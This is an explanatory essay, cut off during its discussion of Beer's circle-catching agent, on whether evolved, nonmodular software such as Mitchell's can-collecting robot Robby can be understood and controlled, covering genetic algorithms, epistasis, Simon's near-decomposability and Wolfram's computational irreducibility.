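# Can evolved, nonmodular software be understood and controlled by its designers?

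## How software is evolved, and what makes it nonmodular

Evolutionary computation is a family of programming methods in which a computer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and makes new candidates by copying and altering those that scored well. A person writes the scoring rule, chooses the components candidates are built from and starts the run, but does not write the final solution. After some hundreds of rounds, the computer returns a factory schedule, a circuit layout, a game strategy or a working program. John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed the best-known of these methods, the genetic algorithm, in the 1960s and 1970s.

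Evolved programs often work without being divided into parts that each have a job. Human programmers carefully split a large program into modules so that someone can repair the part that prints invoices without reading the part that calculates tax. Philosophers and programmers disagree about how the lack of such parts affects repair, prediction and responsibility, partly because they mean different things by "modular", "understand" and "control".

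### The genetic algorithm

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in no more than 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (10 for forward, 00 for backward, 01 for left, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits spells out a whole route. The simple algorithm then runs like this:

1. The computer fills a population with random strings. Nearly all of them are hopeless routes.
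2. It scores every string with a fitness function. Here it lets the robot follow the route and measures how far from the exit the robot ends up; the shorter the distance, the higher the fitness.
3. It draws two parents at random, with the odds tilted towards high scores. A good string may become a parent many times over, and a poor one occasionally gets its chance.
4. It usually crosses the parents over, which means cutting both at the same random point and swapping the tails. The strings 10000100 and 11111111, cut after the third bit, give 10011111 and 11100100.
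5. It mutates the two offspring by flipping each bit with some very small probability, such as one in a thousand.
6. When there are enough offspring, they replace the old population and the computer goes back to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is called a generation, and a run typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more. A population of 100 strings over 500 generations gives about 50,000 trials, while the number of possible routes has 61 digits. Because almost every step involves chance, two runs on the same problem usually differ in their details.

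The fitness function is the only statement of the goal that enters the process. If it measures only distance from the exit, a route that scrapes along the wall scores the same as one down the middle of the room.

In biological terms, the string of bits is the genotype, the encoded candidate that the computer varies, and the robot's journey is the phenotype, the behaviour that the encoding produces and the computer scores. How the genotype translates into the phenotype matters a great deal. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) shows this with two attempts to evolve computer programs. In 1959 Friedberg mutated program code directly and found that the mutations in effect randomised what the programs did, so selection had nothing to build on. In 1992 John Koza succeeded using much the same principle of variation and selection, but he represented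 programs as trees and recombined their branches.

### Genetic programming

Koza's method is genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are executable programs. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli list what the user has to supply: the terminals (inputs and constants), the functions that may combine them, the fitness measure, settings such as population size, and a rule for stopping. After that, people usually don't intervene until the run ends.

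Their worked problem is to find a program whose output equals x² + x + 1 for inputs between −1 and +1, given only the four operations of arithmetic, the variable x and some constants. Suppose the population contains these two programs, which a programmer would write as x·x + (x − 2) and (x + 1)·3:

```
      +                 *
    /   \             /   \
   *     -           +     3
  / \   / \         / \
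 x   x x   2       x   1
```

To cross them over, the computer picks a point in each tree and swaps the branches that start there. If it picks the minus sign in the left tree and the plus sign in the right one, x − 2 and x + 1 trade places. The table gives the outputs at three test inputs, with the total error as the score (lower is better).

| Program | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
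| Target: x² + x + 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| First parent: x·x + (x − 2) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 9 |
| Second parent: (x + 1)·3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| First child: x·x + (x + 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second child: (x − 2)·3 | −9 | −6 | −3 | 23 |

The first child is a perfect solution and the second is worse than either parent. Such luck is rare in real runs. If the cut in the right-hand tree had fallen on the constant 3, the first child would have been x·x + 3, with an error of 6. Because the parents swap whole branches, every child is a program that runs, even if its output is wrong. In mutation, the computer replaces a branch with a randomly generated one.

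A newer variant, LLM-guided evolution, uses a large language model for the variation step. The model takes high-scoring programs as text and writes altered versions, which the computer then scores and selects among as before.

### Epistasis

The branch x + 1 did nothing remarkable in the second parent, where the program multiplied it by three, but it completed the answer when moved next to x·x. Its usefulness depended on the code around it. Geneticists call this kind of dependence epistasis, which Wagner and Altenberg define as the influence of the gene at one place on the effects of gene variants at other places.

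A floor-mopping robot illustrates the consequences. Two of its genes can each be on or off, and its score is the number of tiles it mops. In the first design, gene A makes the robot turn right when it meets a wall, and gene B makes it turn right when it meets a chair. In the second design, both genes respond to the wall. Either gene alone turns the robot 90 degrees and sends it along the wall, but both together turn it 180 degrees and send it back over the floor it has just mopped.

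| Gene A | Gene B | Tiles, first design (additive) | Tiles, second design (epistatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 10 | 10 |
| on | off | 14 | 14 |
| off | on | 13 | 13 |
| on | on | 17 | 6 |

Testing each gene separately gives only the first three rows, which are the same for both designs, so these tests can't distinguish between them. Gene A adds four tiles and gene B adds three, so the natural prediction for the pair is 10 + 4 + 3 = 17. This is correct for the first design, but the second scores 6, which is eleven tiles below the prediction and worse than having neither gene. The epistasis is the pair's score minus the two single-gene scores, plus the baseline: 17 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 0 in the first design, and 6 − 14 − 13 + 10 = −11 in the second.

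Two genes that may interact can be tested together as well as separately, but the number of tests needed can grow quickly as genes are added. If the effects of twenty on-off genes simply add, 21 tests are enough to predict every combination. But if any gene may alter the effect of any others, all 1,048,576 combinations have to be tested.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the two extremes with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who has to find all ten settings at once can expect to try fifty billion billion combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can work on one dial at a time and needs about five hundred tries.

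### Near-decomposability and two kinds of modularity

Most complex things lie somewhere between the silent safe and the clicking one. Simon was mainly interested in systems he called nearly decomposable, whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups.

His example is a building with perfect outside insulation. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have reached nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at about the same temperature.

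If all cubicles have the same heat capacity, the temperature T of cubicle i changes at the rate

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ measures how readily heat passes between cubicles i and j. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Write these numbers in a square table, with the cubicles of each room listed together, and all the large ones fall into blocks along the diagonal. Two things follow. Over a short time each room behaves almost as if the others were not there. Over a long time a room depends on the others only in aggregate, so that one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

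Such a system is much easier to understand because there are fewer interactions to track. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, and every pair may matter. If the parts are instead sorted into ten groups of ten that affect each other only as wholes, there are 450 pairs of parts within the groups and 45 pairs of groups, a tenth as many interactions in total. Simon suspected that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this kind of order, because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than we are capable of. He left open whether the world really is hierarchic, which would explain why we can understand it, or only seems so because we overlook the parts that aren't.

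"Modular" can describe a system's connections or its operations, and a system can be modular in one sense but not the other. A system is structurally modular if its parts form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. A capacity of the system is functionally modular if it divides into sub-operations, and one can change each of them and trace the effect on the whole.

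A staircase light often has one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Its structure is tidy, with two separate switches and a little wire between them. But neither switch has the fixed function of turning the light on, because the effect of each depends on the position of the other, as with the second mopping robot. Two switches are easy to follow, but if there were forty along a corridor, someone who could see only one couldn't work out how the light was controlled. A telephone has the opposite combination, a tangled structure with separate functions. Its calendar and calculator run on the same densely wired chip, yet a programmer can change how the calculator rounds its results, predict the effect, and leave the calendar unchanged.

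### Dividing a system in order to explain it

Scientists usually explain a complicated system by identifying its functional and structural modules and matching them up. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson examined this strategy in cell biology, genetics and neuroscience. They called its two parts decomposition, which means dividing a system into functions and structural components, and localization, which means attributing particular functions to particular structures.

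In *Understanding non-modular functionality*, the philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen set out the procedure in steps, which a washing machine can illustrate. First, one chooses the phenomenon to explain, which here is that dirty laundry goes in and comes out clean and damp. Next, one divides this capacity into simpler operations that would together produce it, such as letting water in, warming it, tumbling the clothes, draining and spinning. Separately, one divides the machine itself into parts, such as a valve, a heating element, a drum with a motor, and a pump. Finally, one maps the operations onto the parts. The valve lets the water in, the element warms it, the pump drains it, and the motor both tumbles and spins the clothes.

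If an operation can't be matched to any part, the list of operations or the list of parts may be wrong, or the investigator may have misidentified the phenomenon and must start again. A successful mapping lets the investigator make predictions. For example, if a washing machine's heating element burns out, the machine will wash the clothes in cold water but otherwise work as usual.

The motor shows that the mapping need not be one to one, but operations must have some identifiable basis in the parts, and a change to one operation must not spread through the rest in ways nobody can follow. Evolved programs can fail both conditions. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's example is Robby, a simulated can-collecting robot with recognisable habits that no particular set of genes is dedicated to producing.

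### Why selection does not keep parts separate

The fitness function scores what a candidate does. Two mopping robots that clean 17 tiles therefore get the same score, and the same chance of leaving offspring, even if the genes of one work separately and those of the other are entangled. Mutation and crossover change genes at random places, so any gene may come to serve any function that raises the score, and a gene that already serves one function may pick up a second. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen trace the structural side of Robby's nonmodularity to the fact that any element can be put to any use. If a human programmer made the invoice printer also calculate tax, colleagues would object, but no one reviews candidates for such double use during an evolutionary run.

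The same goes for anything else that a fitness function leaves out. *Out of Control*, a popular account of early work on artificial evolution, describes a run in which Koza's system evolved a formula to sort about 200 points by which of two intertwined spirals they lay on. The formula sorted every point correctly, but nothing in the run had rewarded brevity, and the formula was enormously long.

Wagner and Altenberg add the subtler reason that modularity concerns how a design varies, so it is not a property of an individual in the way that speed or accuracy is. A modular program and a tangled one may behave identically and differ only in what happens to their mutated descendants. Modularity can therefore evolve only by association with something that selection acts on directly.

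If separate genes serve separate functions, an improvement to one function is less likely to harm the others, so a lineage with this arrangement should adapt faster. But Wagner and Altenberg report that selection for faster adaptation is effective only without recombination. Recombination, which genetic algorithms perform through crossover, shuffles the genes and so separates the helpful arrangement from the improvements it made possible.

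Simon, on the other hand, argues that complex things should evolve far more quickly through stable intermediate forms, so those around us should mostly be hierarchic. He illustrates this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever he puts them down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces each and then joins them, so an interruption loses him very little work. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption as each part is added, Simon calculates that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch.

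However, the parable is about things assembled piece by piece, and it is not obvious how far it applies to software. In the simple genetic algorithm, every candidate is a full-length string from the first generation onwards, and in genetic programming every candidate is a program that runs, so neither method has half-built candidates that could fall apart like the watches in the parable.

*Going Back to our Roots*, a mid-2000s position paper by Timmis, Amos and colleagues, put the useful range of genetic programming at programs comparable to 50 to 250 lines of code. For larger programs, they wrote, engineers had to build modularity into the solutions, for instance by providing for subroutines. Experimenters have also got modules to evolve by varying the task during a run.

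### Understanding and control

Drawing on the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen hold that someone understands a system to the extent that they can correctly answer what-if questions about it, such as how it would behave if a part or condition were different. This is different from feeling that one understands the system, since a person can have that feeling and still get the answers wrong. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and can be tested.

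Control is the ability to keep a system's behaviour within intended limits, to correct it predictably and to stop it. Someone can control a system with very little understanding of its machinery, or understand the machinery without being able to control it. A bus driver keeps the bus in its lane, corrects it when it drifts and stops it at the lights, but may not know what would happen if the brake fluid boiled or a valve stuck. An off-duty mechanic riding as a passenger could explain those failures but has no way to slow the bus down.

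Correcting a system predictably requires some understanding of it, because one must know what at least some interventions will do, as a driver knows what pressing the pedal does. How much more one needs to know depends on where one has to intervene. An owner can stop either mopping robot by unplugging it, without knowing anything about its genes. But to predict what switching off gene B will do when both genes are on, the owner must know which design the robot has, because it will mop three fewer tiles in the first design and eight more in the second.

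## The argument that nonmodular programs exceed human understanding

Biologists and philosophers often explain the difficulty of evolved designs by their unfamiliarity. Selection builds on whatever is already there, so the result rarely looks like anything an engineer would draw. But people get used to unfamiliar things, and someone who moves to a city with a baffling tram network usually knows it well enough after a month. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that some evolved designs pose a further problem, which familiarity doesn't cure, because they do not divide in the way that human understanding requires. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and modularity*, put the same case to cognitive scientists. The argument runs like this:

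1. To understand a system is to be able to answer what-if questions about it correctly.
2. People work out the answers from a representation of the system, such as a diagram, a set of equations or a mental picture. The answers are reliable only if the modularity of the representation matches the modularity of the system.
3. Selection can produce a capacity that does not divide into sub-operations whose changes a person could trace.
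4. Therefore, evolution can create designs that lie beyond the understanding of unaided human beings.

A house illustrates the premise about representations. Suppose a tenant thinks the shower and the kitchen tap have separate hot-water pipes, when they actually share a narrow one, so the shower turns cold whenever the tap is running. Asked what would happen to the shower if the tap were on, the tenant gives the wrong answer. Adding the shared pipe to the tenant's picture of the plumbing corrects it. Someone can therefore understand a system whose parts depend on each other, but their representation has to include every dependence that matters.

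A single shared pipe does not make a system hard to understand. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen are concerned with systems in which each local change has so many effects elsewhere that no representation small enough for a person to use could track them. They note that human working memory may hold only about seven items, which would limit how complicated our inferences can be. Their conclusion therefore requires both that a program lack clean modules and that it have too many interactions for a person to reason through. Their evidence that selection produces such programs is Robby, the can-collecting robot.

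### Robby's task and scores

Melanie Mitchell invented Robby to teach people about genetic algorithms, and she explains the task in lectures for Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site. Robby moves around a walled ten-by-ten grid in which about half the squares hold an empty soda can. It has no memory and can detect only what is on its own square and the four squares next to it.

Each of these five squares may be empty, hold a can or be a wall, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A strategy lists one action for each combination. The seven possible actions are to move north, south, east or west, move in a random direction, stay put, or try to pick up a can. Writing each action as a digit turns the strategy into a string of 243 digits, which are Robby's genes. There are 7²⁴³ possible strategies, a number with 206 digits.

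Robby gains ten points for each can it picks up and loses five for each crash into a wall. The most it can expect to score is about 500. A strategy's fitness is its average score over many random layouts of cans. Before running the genetic algorithm, Mitchell wrote her own strategy, in which Robby picks up a can if there is one on its square, moves to a neighbouring can if there isn't, and moves in a random direction if there is no neighbouring can either. In her Complexity Explorer lecture, she reports that this strategy averaged 346 points and the best evolved one averaged 486.

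The best robot of the first generation averaged −81 because it walked into a wall, was then in the same situation as before, and walked into the wall again until its time ran out. By generation 10, the best robot stood still and scored zero. The best score was 240 by generation 200 and 492 by generation 1,000.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated the experiment. After about 800 generations, their evolved robots began to beat a strategy written by a human programmer, and the best eventually scored 480. They report the human strategy's score as 420 in the preprint of the philosophical paper and 440 in the cognitive science paper. Both figures are well above Mitchell's 346, so the size of the evolved robot's lead depends a good deal on which human strategy it is compared with. But the argument is based on how the evolved robot works, so it would be much the same if the lead were smaller.

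### Why Robby leaves cans behind

The evolved Robby sometimes stands on a can and walks away without picking it up, which looks like a mistake. In another Complexity Explorer lecture, Mitchell describes how she worked out the reason by watching her own strategy and the evolved one on many different layouts.

When Robby is in the same square as the middle can in a row of three, Mitchell's strategy has Robby pick up that can, move to one side, for example west, and pick up the can there. The eastern can is now two squares away, which is out of range, so Robby wanders off at random. Under the evolved strategy, Robby leaves the middle can in place, moves west and picks up the can there. Robby then goes back because the middle can is still in the next square, and from there can detect the eastern can and collect all three. The middle can serves as a marker that makes up for Robby's lack of memory.

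Leaving a can is useful only if other genes bring Robby back to it. In a simplified version of the trick, one gene sets what Robby does when it stands on a can with cans to the east and west. Another sets what it does on an empty square with a single can to the east. If the remaining genes behave sensibly, Robby collects the following number of cans before it loses sight of the rest:

| Action on a can between two others | Then moves east towards a lone can | Then moves north instead |
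|---|---|---|
| Move west, leaving the can | 3 | 1 |
| Pick up the can | 2 | 2 |

Leaving the middle can gains Robby a can if another gene sends Robby back east, and loses a can if none does. Nobody could tell whether leaving it was a good idea by looking only at the gene for that can.

The real strategy is much less tidy than this. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen studied the best robot of their 1,500th generation and found that it left markers only in certain situations, and in slightly different ways in each. They concluded that the marker strategy was a collection of separately evolved tricks. It was also mixed up with a movement pattern they call the vacuum-cleaner strategy. When much of the grid is empty, Robby follows the walls, turns towards the centre when it detects a can, uses markers if possible, and then returns to the south wall to continue its round. At one corner it bounces off the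 wall, which widens the area it searches.

### Three obstacles to understanding

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen find three connected obstacles to understanding this robot. One is that neither strategy has its own genes, so there is no level of organisation between the single moves and the behaviour as a whole. They call this a flat hierarchy, in contrast to the nearly decomposable systems that Simon thought we could understand.

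The strategies also interact strongly. Changing a gene that helps Robby leave markers may also change how it follows walls, and nobody can improve the bounce without affecting the rest of the navigation. It is therefore almost impossible to predict how a partial change to one strategy will affect the score.

Finally, the value of a strategy depends on Robby's surroundings. Markers are useless unless cans lie in clusters. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen placed a few extra walls at random on the grid, their best robot's average score collapsed.

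Of the 243 situations, 81 are impossible because they have Robby standing inside a wall. Another 34 have walls on opposite sides of Robby, which can't happen on a ten-by-ten grid whose only walls are at the edge. Selection therefore never tested the actions for these 34 situations. Extra walls may create these situations, and may also trigger edge-following moves in the middle of the grid. Because Robby has no memory, a single bad rule can trap it. If it gets stuck against a wall after 50 of its 200 moves, it will crash 150 times and lose 750 points, more than all the cans are worth.

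The collapse is better evidence that Robby is fragile than that it is incomprehensible. Someone who knew that Robby finds its way by following walls could predict, without running the simulation, that extra walls would cause trouble, but would find it much harder to predict how many points Robby would lose. The other two obstacles support the argument more directly because they concern the effects of changing the program itself.

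Robby is easier to investigate than many evolved systems in one respect. Its genes are its rules of behaviour, with no process of development or translation in between, so anyone can read off what each gene does in the situation it applies to. But Robby is a single, very simple example, and Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen stress that it shows only what selection can produce.

### Which what-if questions are hard

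Some what-if questions about Robby are much harder to answer than others. Finding out what it will do in a given situation requires looking up a single digit. Working out where it will go on a given layout requires squared paper, up to 200 look-ups, and a die for the random moves. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen are chiefly concerned with how the average score would change if a gene were different, which is a harder kind of question.

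A patient clerk with squared paper could do even this. Trying an altered strategy on 100 layouts takes 20,000 look-ups, or about 28 hours at five seconds each. The work would be tedious, but it needs no insight that human beings lack. If using squared paper means the clerk is no longer unaided, then long division with large numbers is also beyond unaided understanding, and the conclusion that nonmodular programs are beyond it too becomes much less surprising.

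A computer can do the clerk's work almost at once. Suppose it simulates ten million moves a second, so that 100 sessions take a five-hundredth of a second. Each gene has six alternatives to its present action, which gives the following numbers of altered robots:

| Genes changed at once | Altered robots | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,458 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 1,058,508 | 35 minutes |
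| 3 | 510,200,856 | 12 days |
| 4 | about 184 billion | 12 years |

These totals include the 115 genes that are never used on the ordinary grid. Leaving them out reduces the single changes to 768 and the triple changes to about 74 million, but the numbers become unmanageable again with four or five changes at once. Detecting small differences in score would also take more than 100 sessions, because the score depends partly on the luck of the layout.

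Nobody needs the whole table to find out what would happen if genes 12, 80 and 197 were different, because the computer can run that one robot. The growth in the number of combinations matters when an engineer knows the result they want and has to find a change that produces it, as is usual in repairs. For example, the engineer may want Robby to cope with extra walls without collecting fewer cans on the ordinary grid. The simulator can test any change the engineer suggests, but it can't identify which changes are worth testing. An engineer repairing a washing machine that doesn't heat the water can start with the heating element, but Robby may have no comparable part to check. The engineer may then have to search through combinations of genes or run the genetic algorithm again with walls on the grid. The new run might well work, but it could settle on a quite different solution, as Kuorikoski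 and Pöyhönen point out, and somebody would have to study that robot from the beginning.

### Whether computed answers count as understanding

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept that brute calculation can produce understanding if we judge the inferences of a person and a computer working together, even though only the person can have the feeling of understanding. In the cognitive science paper, they also say that scientific understanding lies in a research community's ability to reason about things and manipulate them, not in individual heads.

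This concession weakens the conclusion considerably. Researchers don't work unaided, and if a community with computers can be said to understand a program, the limit on what one person can understand alone is roughly like the limit on what one person can lift without a crane. Analysing evolved programs is even a classroom exercise. In *A Genetic Algorithm for Robby the Robot*, Marshall asks undergraduates to evolve Robby and suggests that they analyse the results by changing certain genes and observing the effect.

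This may seem to make understanding too easy. A child who had Robby's genome and a simulator could report the score of any altered robot, but most of us would hesitate to say that the child understood Robby. If asked what would happen if no two cans ever lay close together, the child would run the simulation and read out a number. Mitchell can say without running anything that the markers would bring no benefit, since there would be no neighbouring cans to come back for. She can also say that a robot able to see two squares away would have less use for markers, which the child's simulator can't test until someone rewrites it.

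Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen can accommodate this difference if understanding comes in degrees. Mitchell answers more questions than the child because her knowledge carries over to cases nobody has simulated. The child and the simulator still understand something, and they do far better on exact scores than Mitchell would alone.

The human-computer pair also has a practical limit. Robby's world is a computer program, so a simulation of it leaves nothing out. If an evolved program controls a real pump, the simulation has to represent the pump, the pipes and the water, and it will give wrong answers wherever it omits a connection that matters, as the tenant's picture of the plumbing did.

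### Whether naming the strategy is partial understanding

Mitchell discovered the marker strategy without dividing the genome into parts, but her description still lets readers answer what-if questions correctly. If someone removed the middle can while Robby was at the western one, Robby would lose track of the can to the east. If Robby had a memory, it could pick up the middle can at once and still return. By Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's standard, anyone who can work this out understands part of what Robby does.

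They grant that the marker and vacuum-cleaner strategies look like the middle-level operations that an explanation needs. But they hold that naming these strategies is not enough to understand the whole behaviour, because leaving a can helps only through the way it works with the rest of the navigation. We can use the description to explain why Robby leaves cans in clusters, but not to work out what the score would be if Robby left them in one more situation, or one fewer.

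A person can recognise and use patterns in Robby's behaviour, but cannot work out the exact effect of most changes to its genes without a computer. The argument therefore establishes a limit on certain what-if questions, but does not show that the whole design is beyond us. Mitchell is rather pessimistic, and just after explaining the marker trick she tells her students that the results of genetic algorithms are typically very hard or impossible to analyse. Even with a small robot whose behaviour she could watch on a screen, she found the analysis took a lot of work.

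### Whether the modularity requirement is too strict

The premise that a representation must match the modularity of the system draws on Woodward's account of causation. Woodward represents a causal system as a set of equations, one for each mechanism. If the equations are right, it should be possible in principle to interfere with one mechanism without changing the others.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has objected that ordinary machines often fail this test. Her best-known example is the carburettor, which mixed air and fuel in older car engines. Its geometry affects several of the relations between air pressure, airflow and fuel at once, so a mechanic can't change one of these relations by reshaping the chamber without changing others. Yet engineers understand carburettors well. Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman reply that if nobody could, even in principle, disrupt one relation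 without disrupting the other, the two relations don't belong to distinct mechanisms, and a correct model shouldn't treat them as if they did.

If Cartwright is right, Robby's lack of modularity doesn't show that he is beyond understanding, since engineers can work with carburettors, which aren't modular either. Woodward's condition doesn't show that Robby is beyond understanding either, because in one sense he satisfies it. An experimenter can change any gene without changing the other 242, and Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen themselves describe the single genes as trivially modular. The list of 243 rules, together with the rules of the grid, is a correct modular representation of Robby, and anyone with the time to work through it can get correct answers.

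Robby lacks a shorter representation, made up of perhaps five or ten operations that one could alter separately. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen likewise write that explanation would require an extra level between the single moves and the whole strategy. This makes the length of the description the obstacle, but they deny that understanding consists in having an economical description. They can consistently reply that people need short descriptions to reason correctly because their working memory is small, even if brevity isn't what understanding is. In that case, the limit depends on human memory as much as on Robby, and better tools can move it.

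### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, who founded and runs the software company Wolfram Research, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, which means that we can't find out what they will do faster than by carrying out every step, or describe their course more briefly than by running them. A clock, by contrast, is reducible. To find out where the hour hand will be in 1,000 hours, we can divide by twelve and use the remainder to see that it will be four hours ahead of its current position.

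*Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (Wolfram Institute, 2024) looks for the simplest possible model of evolution. It uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and its neighbours' colours. Placing each new row under the last builds up a pattern. With three colours and one neighbour on each side, 26 entries in the rule can vary. Each can change to either of two other colours, so there are 52 possible mutations.

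Wolfram starts with a rule whose pattern dies out immediately. He then makes random mutations one at a time and rejects any that shorten the pattern's life or make it go on forever. The fitness function measures only how many steps the pattern lasts. This simple procedure produced elaborate patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps.

Wolfram concluded that the patterns' complexity was necessary for their long lives and did not come from accidents of evolutionary history. He tested a smaller family of automata, with two colours and two neighbours on each side, where he could run all of the roughly two billion rules. About 75 million of them produce patterns that eventually die out. One pattern lasts 151 steps and looks as if somebody could have designed it for the purpose. Another behaves in an apparently random way and then happens to stop after 308 steps. Because he had run every rule,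 Wolfram knew that no simpler pattern in the family lasted as long.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's argument doesn't rule out that a programmer could write a tidy Robby that scores as well as the evolved one. Wolfram's family of automata contained no tidy alternative, but a programmer doesn't have to work within that family. Anyone who wants a program that stops after 308 steps can write one that counts to 308. The lack of a tidy alternative therefore depends on the components Wolfram allowed, and in evolved software, people choose the components.

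Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common wherever a process selects only for results. According to lesson notes on Wolfram Cloud, selection acts on an overall measure of fitness, while the underlying systems are capable of arbitrarily complex behaviour, so the ways they achieve fitness will be full of irreducibility. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram says that we have no scientific big picture of what goes on inside neural networks. He builds much simpler learning systems in the essay and, in a passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2024), describes learning in them as a way of putting together "lumps of irreducible computation".

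If he is right, a computer helps less than Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's concession suggests. It can still answer a what-if question by running the altered program, but it can't skip any steps. This hardly matters for a short program like Robby's. For a program that runs for months, a prediction is useful only if the simulation runs faster than the program. Some questions may stay unanswered however long the simulation runs, such as whether a pattern that has survived a million steps will ever die out.

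It is hard to show that a particular process is irreducible, because one that looks random may have a shortcut nobody has found. Robby seems at least partly reducible, since someone who knows about the markers and the wall-following can predict a good deal of its behaviour without consulting the genome. In another essay, which the aggregator daily.dev summarises, Wolfram qualifies his picture by arguing that simple goals force evolved systems into pockets of reducibility, where they behave rather like mechanisms whatever the goal. On this view, a robot that evolved simply to collect cans should have some habits that a person can recognise and describe, even if no parts of its genes correspond to them.

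## Explaining an evolved system without dividing it into modules

Anyone who watches Robby can see that it follows walls, although no group of its genes is dedicated to doing so. Several philosophers and computer scientists think such cases are normal, and that people can explain a system without first finding parts that each do one thing. They disagree with Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, who hold that modularity is necessary for understanding. An investigator can instead follow how everything in the system changes together over time, disable its elements in many combinations and measure the damage, or trace the mutations that produced it.

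### Continuous reciprocal causation

Two people carrying a wardrobe down a narrow staircase constantly adjust to each other. If the person in front slows down, the person behind leans back and takes more of the weight, so the person in front speeds up again. Because each person's movements depend on the other's, it would be odd to ask which of them steered the wardrobe round the corner.

The philosopher Andy Clark discussed this kind of relationship in his 1997 book *Being There*, under the name of continuous reciprocal causation. Mathematicians say that two such things are coupled. If x and y are their states, each changes at a rate that depends on both:

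dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y).

Nobody can calculate the course of x first and the course of y afterwards, because each calculation needs the other's result at every moment.

A system with coupled parts can still be easy to divide. The rooms in Simon's building constantly exchange heat, yet one can study each room's behavior over several hours without considering the others. Dividing a system becomes hard when its parts influence each other about as strongly as they influence themselves.

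The philosopher Michael Wheeler argued in 2005 that as continuous reciprocal causation increases, it becomes harder to specify "distinct and robust causal-functional roles" for a system's parts, and harder to explain the whole by the properties of a few subsystems (quoted in Zednik 2011, *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*). Many philosophers concluded that strongly coupled systems need a different kind of explanation, which describes how the whole changes over time. An evolved agent with a very small artificial brain has become a standard test of this idea.

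### Beer's circle-catching agent

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed a simulated disc-shaped agent that slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. The agent has to catch circles by ending up underneath them and avoid diamonds by moving out of the way. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42. The agent detects them with seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees, and the nearer an object is along a ray, the stronger the signal.

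The agent's network has 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, send signals to five interneurons, which also send signals to one another and to themselves. The interneurons drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. The left and right halves of the network are mirror images. Leaving out some details, the state s of each neuron follows the equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ oⱼ + Iᵢ,

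where oⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼᵢ is the strength of its connection to neuron i, and Iᵢ is any signal from a ray. If these inputs stay constant, the neuron's state drifts towards their total. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly it does so. A neuron that starts at 0 and receives a steady input of 1 will reach about 0.63 after one time constant and 0.95 after three. Each neuron therefore lags behind what is happening, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

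A genetic algorithm set the connection strengths, time constants and other parameters. It scored each agent on its horizontal distance from each of 24 falling objects at the end of the fall. Agents scored higher for ending close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of 14 evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 objects and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 objects dropped from random positions.

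This agent moves under a falling object, sweeps from side to side beneath it a few times, and then settles there or moves away. The scoring rule did not reward sweeping. Beer suggests sweeping helps because the seven rays give a picture so coarse that a distant circle and a distant diamond look almost the same from any one position.

Beer next tested the agent as a psychologist might test an animal. He removed corners from the diamond and found that a single corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid it, while the corner facing the agent made little difference. The agent therefore responded mainly to width. When the shapes were between a circle and a diamond, it usually caught objects less than about 33 units wide and avoided wider ones. However, it also caught many objects about 40 units wide, which are nearly diamonds.

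He also swapped circles for diamonds, and vice versa, at different moments during the fall. If the agent decided at a particular moment, swaps before that moment should have changed the outcome and later ones should not. Instead, the agent's commitment came and went several times, and became stable only when it had nearly finished moving. Little in the network corresponded to a decision step or a circle-detecting neuron.

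### Agent and environment as one system

Beer therefore began by studying the agent and the falling object together. Together they have 16 quantities, each with its own equation: the states of the 14 neurons, the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, and its height above the agent. Nobody can picture a curve in 16 dimensions, so he looked for three quantities that would make the pattern visible. The object's horizontal position, its height and the output of interneuron 9 worked best.

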